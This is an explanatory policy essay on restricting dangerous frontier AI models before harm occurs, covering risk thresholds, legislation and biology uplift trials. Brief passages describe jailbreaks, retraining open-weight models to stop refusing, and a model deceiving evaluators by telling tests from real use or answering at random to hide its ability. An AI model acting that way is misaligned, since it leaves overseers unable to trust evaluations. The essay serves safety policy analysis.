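# Intolerably dangerous AI models and the case for restricting them before harm occurs

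## What is being proposed, and the terms needed to follow it

Preemptive restriction of artificial intelligence (AI) models is the proposal that governments should stop companies from training, releasing or sharing certain models before those models have hurt anyone. It applies to the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only to those that could lead to mass casualties or to the breakdown of services a whole society depends on.

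There are now several versions of the proposal. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, which would be subject to such a rule, argued in June 2026 that the most advanced models should be tested and audited much as aircraft are, and that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they fall short. *Check Before Launch* (2026), from the think tank Third Way, proposes that a model that fails a mandatory review should not reach the public. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute on 4 December 2026, goes further. It would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys such systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

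### What the argument needs

The argument has three premises, and it needs all of them.

The harm would have to be extreme. Most of what goes wrong with AI, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, does not qualify, and ordinary law deals with it afterwards, with varying success. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave examples of abilities that might qualify: letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, hacking on a scale that could cause catastrophe, or evading human control through deception. They admitted that they did not know where to draw the line, and attempts to define it numerically are disputed.

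To justify a ban, a model's safeguards would also have to be too weak to reliably keep people from using its dangerous abilities. Holden Karnofsky expressed this as a conditional promise in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model could coach someone through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer may deploy it only if a determined person would reliably fail to get that coaching, and may keep it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

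Finally, nobody could undo the damage afterwards. Deaths are permanent, and so is the spread of a model once people have downloaded it. But a company that runs a faulty model on its own computers can repair or withdraw it the day the fault is discovered. The case for restricting such a model in advance is weaker, unless it could do severe damage before the company acts.

### Models, weights and safeguards

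A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model is a network of nodes, and the strength of each connection between nodes is a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake, the training algorithm adjusts the weights. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer.

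Training produces the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of them and the chips to run the model can use and alter it without asking the developer. Building a frontier model from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while running one costs far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers like it as a trigger for rules because officials can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Anderljung and colleagues suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as an initial threshold for identifying models that might need regulation, but acknowledged that developers could reach the same ability with less compute by using better data or algorithms. Training compute has since become a less reliable guide to ability. Bengio and colleagues found that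 recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer during use.

Bengio and colleagues describe seven degrees of release, from a model that no outsider can access to one whose weights, code and training data anyone may download and use freely. The most important division for policy falls in the middle of this scale, between closed and open-weight models. With a closed model, people send requests to the company's computers, through an app or from their own software, and the weights stay with the company. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. This lets researchers examine the model, people adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But once the weights are released, they can't be recalled. If a hosting site deletes its copy, that will put off casual misusers, but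 a motivated person will find another copy.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, add filters that check inputs and outputs, and watch accounts for suspicious use. A jailbreak is a way of getting past these measures, often a particular pattern of dialogue that leads the model to break its own rules. In tests described in the *International AI Safety Report*'s *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts, which is a poor record for safeguards meant to prevent mass casualties. The company behind a closed model can at least notice repeated attempts and cut off the user. With an open-weight model, the attacker can skip the jailbreak and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

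### Where a rule can act

A government that wants to act before harm can do so at five points in a model's life:

- Training. A rule forbids a training run, or allows it only on conditions, so that the dangerous model never exists.
- Use inside the company. A rule limits what a developer may do with a finished model that it has not released, such as setting it to write the company's code or run its research.
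- Release. A rule makes the developer pass a test or obtain approval before outsiders get the model, or forbids it to publish the weights.
- Access by particular users. A rule lets some people or organisations use the model and keeps others out.
- Copying of the weights. A rule obliges the developer to guard the weights against theft, or bars it from transferring them.

The earlier a restriction applies, the less anyone knows about the model. Before training, nobody can say with confidence what it will be able to do. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, treat that uncertainty as a reason to set limits low and stop early. They argue that once a model exists that can cause catastrophe merely by running, governments have to control the running of models as well as their training. *The Closing Window* (2026)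 likewise argues that officials would then have to find and monitor even small clusters of chips, which would cost far more than not training the model at all. Someone who doubts the danger can cite the same uncertainty as a reason against early limits, since a limit on training will also stop models that would have turned out harmless.

Rules about release are the most familiar, but they don't prevent someone from stealing the weights before release. They also don't cover internal use, and a developer can use a model internally for months while outsiders know little about it, a gap in public knowledge that Bengio and colleagues single out. Limits on particular users can be informal. In mid-2026, OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration then gave the go-ahead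 for a broad launch in July.

### Before harm and after it

Law more often acts after harm has occurred. Liability lets injured people sue, and prosecution punishes offenders, although the prospect of either can make a company careful beforehand. Lawyers call measures taken before the event *ex ante* and measures taken after it *ex post*. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use these terms and argue that governments and companies should act *ex ante* on the worst risks, erring on the side of safety where data are scarce.

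Rules that apply after harm occurs work only if authorities can reach the culprit and money or punishment can make up for the loss. Neither is a safe assumption here. Anderljung and colleagues worried about abilities passing to criminals and hostile governments, whom no regulator can discipline. With open-weight models, it is also unclear who should be held responsible for harm when someone unconnected to the developer has modified the model.

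Withdrawing a model already on the market still counts as acting before harm, provided the order comes in time. Amodei's word "reversed" implies this, and roughly this happened in June 2026, when a US export-control directive suspended Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios observed in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that the government had shown it could stop a frontier model from spreading, but without any clear answer as to who should decide or what evidence should be enough. Such an order works on a closed model but would do little about one that thousands of people had already downloaded.

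In the American debate, "preemption" usually means that federal law overrides state law, not that the government acts before harm occurs. A single bill can do both. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills in Congress in early December that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which would override stronger state laws.

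### Where the idea comes from

Much of the reasoning goes back to Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 that included academics, policy researchers, and staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all of them endorsed every claim. They gave three reasons why the usual approach of regulating AI where people use it, such as in policing or medicine, would not be enough for frontier models.

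They called one the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as it grows, but particular skills can appear abruptly. Their examples were harmless, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and they acknowledged that other researchers dispute whether the jumps are real. They also pointed out that, whether or not the jumps are real, a model can gain abilities after release that earlier tests did not measure. Users find better ways of prompting it, connect it to search engines and other tools, or train it further on specialised data.

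The deployment safety problem is the difficulty of controlling what people do with a model once they have it. This is hard partly because users can jailbreak models, and partly because the same ability often serves both good and bad ends, and the developer may never see the circumstances that distinguish them. Developers also cannot guard against all of a model's misuses if they do not know all of its abilities.

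Another problem is proliferation. Meta announced its model LLaMA in February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers who applied, but within a week people had posted them on several websites. Other companies can also catch up by developing their own models. DeepMind had developed a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. Anderljung and colleagues warned that these examples were not necessarily typical. Unexpected capabilities make proliferation worse, because a developer may not learn that it should have restricted access to a model until the weights are out.

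From this they concluded that regulation must cover development, release and the period after release. They wanted safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, possibly licences. A risk assessment would decide whether a developer could deploy a model freely, with safeguards, or not at all. The rules would cover models that *could* have dangerous abilities, even without proof that they did, which makes the scheme preemptive. In 2023 they did not think any deployed model had yet reached that level.

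A rule that blocks a model's release also stops developers from learning what the release would have revealed, and the paper's own evidence suggests this is a problem for the proposal. Developers had learned a good deal about their models by releasing them to users in stages, and the paper quotes Amodei as saying that some abilities come to light only after a million people have had access to the model. Amodei's later support for blocking does not remove the problem, though staged access for selected users may reduce it.

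The word "intolerable" entered the discussion a year later, on 21 May 2024, when 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in full. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu.ai. Each promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to give specific examples of such situations. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

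The phrase "unless adequately mitigated" means that the test is the risk left over once safeguards are in place, so a very capable model can pass. The companies set the thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and also judge whether a model has crossed them. The text contains no penalty and gives no special weight to irreversible harm. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* (2024), an early critique, regretted that the text had nothing specific on use inside the company, where AI systems might be building further AI.

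The Seoul text defines frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, whereas Anderljung and colleagues had defined frontier models by the danger they might pose. These definitions diverge over time. If the leading model one year can help build a weapon, a model that equals it two years later is just as dangerous but may no longer count as frontier under the Seoul text.

In a statement included in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international safety report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany it. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024).

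METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Every policy it examined in August 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must protect the model's weights better and strengthen its safeguards. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) counted twelve companies that published frameworks in 2025. The companies have carried these out unevenly, and outsiders have trouble checking whether they follow them.

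## What makes a risk intolerable

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two numbers for each kind of harm and add up the results:

risk = (probability of harm 1 × its size) + (probability of harm 2 × its size) + …

Suppose that each year a model has a one in a hundred chance of helping to cause a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and a one in ten chance of contributing to an accident that kills ten. Its risk is 10 + 1, or 11 expected deaths a year. Harms can be added this way only if they are measured in the same unit, so adding deaths to property losses requires deciding what a life is worth. Raman and colleagues point out that people may accept a different amount of risk if officials count lost quality of life instead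 of lost lives.

A government might call a risk intolerable because the expected number of deaths is too high. It would then treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100,000 deaths exactly like 100 certain deaths. Or it might limit the worst outcome and refuse anything that could credibly kill more than, say, 10,000 people, on the grounds that a society recovers more easily from many small accidents than from the loss of a city. How much this limit rules out depends on what counts as "credibly", since a determined person can trace some remote path to catastrophe from almost any technology.

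Governments might also prohibit a technology outright without calculating its risk, as they have in the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that these treaties treat some risks as categorically intolerable, so a state can't justify keeping a biological weapon by showing that it is stored carefully. This approach is harder to apply to AI because, unlike a biological weapon, a frontier model that could help someone make one also has peaceful uses, such as writing software and explaining tax forms.

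The choice between these is partly ethical. Koessler and colleagues note that numerical limits are based mostly on the principle of utility, which concerns total harm and benefit, but that regulators can build in other principles. For example, US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits for the risk to schools, hospitals and prisons.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and size of a harm. Other industries have long used such thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

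A capability threshold sets a limit on what a model can do, such as guiding a novice through making a known pathogen, while a compute threshold sets a limit on the computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk.

Koessler and colleagues describe a trade-off between risk, capability and training compute. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. Training compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models for closer inspection. Capability falls between the two because evaluators can test for it and it tracks danger better than compute does.

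One proposal is to use risk thresholds indirectly, to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the steps by which a model could lead to harm and works out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and a company whose model reaches it must add enough safeguards to bring the risk back down. US nuclear regulators already use risk limits to decide which safety measures are adequate.

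If a company writes down how much risk it will accept before it spends money on a model, it is harder for the company to decide afterward that the model's risk is acceptable, whatever it is. But a numerical limit also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve, and that regulators have the most legitimacy to set them. In June 2024, they found no company that appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept.

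If nobody does the first step, a capability threshold still implies some acceptable level of risk, but nobody knows what it is.

### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed thresholds for eight categories of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
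- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content, including sexual images of children
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption, such as mass unemployment

This list is broader than most companies' lists. A draft from November 2024 covered only abilities that malicious people could exploit. In response to workshops and written feedback, the group added harms that build up slowly.

The longer list fits poorly with the case for blocking models. Discrimination in lending is a serious wrong, but courts can compensate the victims and the lender can change its software. Raman and colleagues partly accept this, saying that some thresholds should trigger more risk management instead of a halt. Many of their thresholds also lack numbers. For instance, the threshold for socioeconomic disruption is that a system could displace "a substantial number of jobs" without adequate remedies, leaving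 large groups in poverty.

They are most precise about weapons. They would regard a model as an intolerable risk if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does any of the following:

- It raises the attacker's probability of success by at least 25 percentage points.
- It raises the accuracy, completeness or some other key quality of the attack plan by at least 25 points on a scale of 0 to 100.
- It takes a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided that this is a gain of at least 10 points.

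The paper gives these increases as percentages, but they are in percentage points. A model meets the first test if it raises the chance of success from 10 to 35 percent, but not if it raises it from 10 to 12.5 percent.

The 25-point figure is provisional. Raman and colleagues describe it as roughly equal to a "Yellow Line" that Anthropic had used in its own testing, and they don't calculate how many deaths it would allow. They argue that the threshold should be well short of expert level because evaluators may underestimate a model, and a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after discovering the mistake. They also want the threshold to come earlier for weapons than for hacking, because software patches are usually quicker and cheaper than new physical defences against a pathogen.

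They argue that some of these thresholds should apply regardless of safeguards, since users can jailbreak a model or retrain it. This is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which a risk is intolerable only if the company has not adequately mitigated it. They also warn against comparing a new model only with models already available, because each release would look harmless beside the previous one while the total risk kept growing.

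Measurement uncertainty can also affect whether a risk counts as intolerable. If a trial finds an increase of 15 points, with a margin of error of 12 points either way, the best estimate is below the 25-point threshold but the upper end, 27, is above it. Raman and colleagues say that developers may compare either number with it, and that they should run a larger study if the margin of error spans the threshold.

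Their case study on deception shows how hard it can be to turn a sensible principle into a number. They are highly confident that nobody should permit a model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. If such a model hid its knowledge of weapons, its developer might release it widely and a terrorist might then use it. But they judged the methods for detecting deception too immature to rely on, so they proposed testing whether a model can tell a test from real use, an ability that deception requires. A model that guesses should be right half the time. If a model is right at least 60 percent of the time, they would treat it as an intolerable risk and stop scaling it up, unless strong evidence shows that it is aligned, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intend.

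The gap between 50 and 60 percent is small. A model that guessed would get at least 60 out of 100 questions right about 3 percent of the time, so evaluators would need a longer test. Raman and colleagues raise the worse problem that a deceptive model could deliberately answer at random and keep scoring 50 percent, however well it understood its situation. They call the 60 percent figure preliminary and advise regulators to rely mainly on the verbal version.

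### The companies' own levels

Raman and colleagues compared company policies in early 2025. Anthropic and Google both considered whether a model could help non-experts obtain and use weapons of mass destruction, though Google's thresholds covered only biological attacks. OpenAI used a graded scale that ran from faster access to public information up to a model that could plan and carry out an entire attack without human help.

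Companies revise these documents often, so the versions described here are dated. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The test in Anthropic's 2025 policy was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. The test in Google DeepMind's September 2025 version was whether helping people with low or medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. This is closer to a risk threshold than the other tests because it considers expected harm.

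OpenAI compares its models with a fixed 2021 baseline, which avoids the problem of comparing each model with the last. Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly used the information on the web in about 2023 as its baseline.

But there is no agreed threshold for "meaningful" or "significantly". Raman and colleagues use "substantial" for their 25-point increase, and note that Anthropic used it for a much higher level, at which a non-expert performs as well as an expert. Two evaluators could read the same results, use the same word and reach opposite decisions. The wording is vague because the evidence may include quiz scores, trials with volunteers and biologists' opinions, which no single number can cover. In practice, this leaves the decision to the company, which stands to profit from the release.

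### Fifty people or a billion dollars

Legislators have defined the size of the harm more exactly. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, covers a "catastrophic risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion. Amendments agreed with the governor later brought it close to California's law, including the 50-person threshold. Both laws mainly require developers to plan, publish and report, and neither lets the state block a dangerous model.

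The same numbers appear in federal proposals. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must be "foreseeable" and that the language mirrors California's. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law.

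The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but covers more causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that helped someone make a nerve agent would therefore fall under this bill but apparently not under Anthropic's draft. The bill leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. Other AI models don't count as "elsewhere", which deals with the moving baseline that worried Raman and colleagues. The bill considers risk mitigation acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

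Fifty casualties is a low threshold, since a single airliner crash can exceed it. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The laws and bills are narrow mainly because of their probability requirements, but these use adjectives such as "foreseeable", "material" and "imminent", and none gives a figure like aviation's one in a billion.

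### One model, many verdicts

If a model adds a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an event that kills 100,000 people, it adds 100 expected deaths a year and about a 1 percent chance of the event over a decade. Tests of whether a risk is intolerable give very different results for such a model.

| Test | Does it stop the model? |
|---|---|
| Limit on total expected deaths | Yes, if the limit is below 100 a year |
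| Limit on the worst outcome | Yes, if the limit is below 100,000 deaths |
| Flat prohibition | Only if the model has the forbidden ability |
| British nuclear limit on each person's risk | No, if the danger is spread across the world |
| US aviation limit, applied per hour | Yes |
| Compute threshold | No, but it may trigger closer inspection |
| Berkeley's 25-point capability threshold | Depends on how the risk arises |
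| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No, though the harm far exceeds their figures |
| Anthropic's draft | Depends on the cause, on "imminent" and on a court |
| FRONTIER Act, benefits test | No, if the benefits are large enough |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Possibly, if the risk counts as "material" |

The nuclear and aviation limits lead to different conclusions because the nuclear limits apply to each person's risk of death, while the aviation limit applies to how often the failure occurs. Spread over eight billion people, 100 expected deaths a year give each person a risk of about one in 80 million, far below the "broadly acceptable" line. If those deaths were all expected in one city of a million people, each resident's risk would be one in 10,000, at the edge of "unacceptable". One chance of failure in a thousand per year is about one in nine million per hour, which is more than 100 times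 the aviation limit, and an airliner carries only a few hundred people.

How much risk a capability threshold allows depends on how often people attempt an attack. Suppose every successful attack kills 100,000 people. If someone makes a serious attempt once in 250 years on average, and the model raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, it adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a successful attack each year. If someone tries once in ten years and the model adds only one percentage point, the added risk is the same, but the threshold stops the model only in the first case. Koessler and colleagues had this weakness in mind when they called capability a proxy for risk.

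The phrase "a single incident" matters as well. Another model might also cause 100 deaths a year, but one at a time, through bad medical advice. Those deaths would be practically certain, yet no single incident would come near the figure of 50 in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. This distinction makes some sense, because doctors, journalists and courts could notice those deaths and get the company to respond, while the first model might show no sign of danger until the day 100,000 people died.

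The word "imminent" could decide the outcome under either federal proposal. In ordinary speech, an imminent disaster is about to happen, and this one has a 10 percent chance of happening in the next hundred years. On that reading, Anthropic's draft would not stop the model. But the FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Under that definition only the risk has to be present, and a model on sale today already poses its risk. An official could therefore suspend the model if a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster per year counts as "material", which the bill leaves open. The developer would no doubt reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, since it would cover almost any material risk from a model already in use.

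The benefits test favours the developer. US agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when weighing regulations, so 100 expected deaths a year come to about $1.3 billion. A widely used frontier model could easily be worth more than that to its users each year. A model would also pass if it sped up medical research enough to save 101 lives a year. The more useful a model is, the more danger the test allows, and part of that danger falls on people who never use the model. Raman and colleagues reject such weighing for intolerable risks, which they call "absolute", but want regulators to weigh benefits for lower risks.

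Under the FRONTIER Act, independent assessors would have to consider benefits when judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate, but the finding needed for an emergency order mentions only the risk. Anthropic's draft brings benefits into the decision to block a model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that a court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

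These tests also apply to one model or developer at a time. If ten companies each released a model like this, and the risks were independent, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 1 percent a year, even if all ten had passed.

### If nobody can estimate the probability

The main objection to defining intolerable risk by numbers is that nobody knows the real figure, which the example assumed to be one in a thousand. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor because they can list most of the ways it might fail. Failures are harder to list for a general-purpose model, because it works in open-ended settings and its reasoning is hard to inspect. Most research on AI catastrophes describes scenarios and offers few methods for estimating their probability.

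Even the estimates for older dangers are uncertain. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that an accidental release from a laboratory could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years and kill up to 80 million people. Other experts heavily contested its assumptions. At 80 million deaths per pandemic, the range is about 6,000 to 143,000 expected deaths a year, so a regulator could not use it to tell whether the risk exceeded a limit of 50,000.

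The usual reply is that an imperfect threshold set early is better than none. Raman and colleagues call for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Developers will release models whether or not anyone has estimated the risk, so a regulator without a threshold has accepted some level of risk without saying which. A threshold also doesn't have to include the least certain number. The frequency of terrorist attempts is mostly guesswork, but evaluators can measure how much a model helps a volunteer with a harmless substitute task. Nuclear engineers made progress in a similar way when their 1975 Reactor Safety Study broke a rare disaster down into smaller failures that they could estimate separately.

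This is a good argument for having thresholds, but a weaker one for any particular number. A threshold of 25 points could be far too strict if attacks are very rare, or far too lax if they are common. Starting with a strict threshold makes sense if letting a dangerous model through would be much worse than delaying a harmless one, and if officials can correct the threshold as they learn more. Raman and colleagues ask for that flexibility. Hashim complains that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a similar problem. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lets an official raise that number but not lower it, although better algorithms will probably make dangerous models possible with less compute.

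## How a model increases the harm one person can do

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other help already available, such as search engines and textbooks. For deliberate attacks, it affects the danger through two quantities:

expected successful attacks per year = attempts per year × chance that each attempt succeeds

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 20 people a year seriously attempt a certain kind of attack, and that each has a 0.5 percent chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.005 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. A model that raises the chance of success to 2 percent raises the expected number to 0.4 a year. If the model also makes the attack look feasible to people who would not otherwise have tried, and attempts rise to 200 a year, the expected number becomes 4. In this example, the extra attempts multiply the expected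 number by ten, compared with four for the better odds.

Uplift studies measure how much a model improves a person's odds of succeeding at a task. Researchers compare how well volunteers do the task with and without the model. These studies can't measure how many people would attempt an attack, so that number remains mostly guesswork.

### Why one hard step matters so much

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to get several things right in turn. Suppose an attack has four steps, and that success at one does not affect the chance of success at the next:

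| Step | Chance without the model | Chance with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 20% | 80% |
| Getting materials | 50% | 50% |
| Laboratory work | 10% | 10% |
| Delivery | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 0.5% | 2% |

The model helps only with planning, but this quadruples the overall chance of success. Even perfect planning could raise that chance only to 2.5 percent, because most attackers would still fail at the other steps.

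If the laboratory work were instead so hard that the chance of getting it right was one in 10,000, the model would still quadruple the overall chance, but 20 attempts a year would produce one successful attack every 2,500 years rather than every 10,000. A single step that the model does not help with can make its help with the others almost irrelevant. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people in the Tokyo subway with the chemical sarin, had money, trained scientists and its own laboratories, yet its attempts in the 1990s to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin caused no known deaths.

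In practice, the steps aren't independent. Someone who can manage the laboratory work can probably manage the planning too, and a model that is good at correcting mistakes may help at several steps. Governments can also lower the overall chance of success by making one step harder. If suppliers checked their customers well enough to halve the chance of getting materials, the 2 percent in the table would fall to 1 percent, however good the model was.

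### Many novices or a few experts

Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the fear behind most biology tests: that a model could act as an expert adviser and greatly increase the number of people able to make a weapon. Experts need an adviser less, but may want help with a related field or to save weeks of reading. There are few experts, but each may have a laboratory and colleagues, and could do far more damage than a novice.

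If each successful attack by the 200 novices above kills ten people, their 2 percent chance of success means 40 expected deaths a year. Suppose that two expert teams also make one attempt each per year, that a success kills 10,000 people, and that a model raises their chance of success from 5 to 10 percent. Expected deaths from the experts rise from 1,000 to 2,000 a year, so helping two teams adds 25 times as many expected deaths as all the novices cause. The comparison could easily go the other way with a contagious disease, because a novice's outbreak may spread as far as an expert's.

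Different defences work against the two groups. A chatbot's refusal may stop a novice who doesn't know how to rephrase the question, but a scientist has plausible reasons for asking and an account with suppliers. Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) describes five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that similarly argues that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other governments must rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme.

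*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers.

### The first trials in biology

The earliest trials found that AI models gave would-be attackers little extra help. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an experiment at the research organisation RAND in which small teams played attackers and spent seven weeks planning biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts graded the plans and found no significant difference in how workable they were. OpenAI ran a trial of GPT-4 with 100 people, half of whom had doctorates and laboratory experience. The trial covered five stages of creating a biological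 threat, and the graders did not know who had used the model, according to the training company AI CERTs. People with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Both trials tested plans on paper, with models that are now long out of date. By May 2025, the results were different. Anthropic asked groups of about eight to ten people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those with the new Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The groups were too small for a precise estimate. But according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which its policy required stricter protections, so it applied them. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, took this as a sign that companies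 were approaching the limits they had set for themselves and needed someone else to set them. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI gave its first High rating for biological risk to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks for a user.

Models were also outscoring most specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, covers practical laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Test-takers must pick out every true statement from a list. Expert virologists, who could look things up but not use AI, averaged 22 percent. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of them, even on questions in their own specialities. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57 percent in April 2026.

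The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says the test measures risk-relevant knowledge, not the ability to misuse biology from start to finish.

### Novices in a laboratory

METR (2026) explains that the o3 result raised the question of whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work otherwise beyond them. In the trial that followed, the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time, without the usual filters for dangerous content, and the other 76 to use only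 the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to succeed. At the actual success rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other people's expectations were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments). Those surveyed forecast that 12 percent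 would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it.

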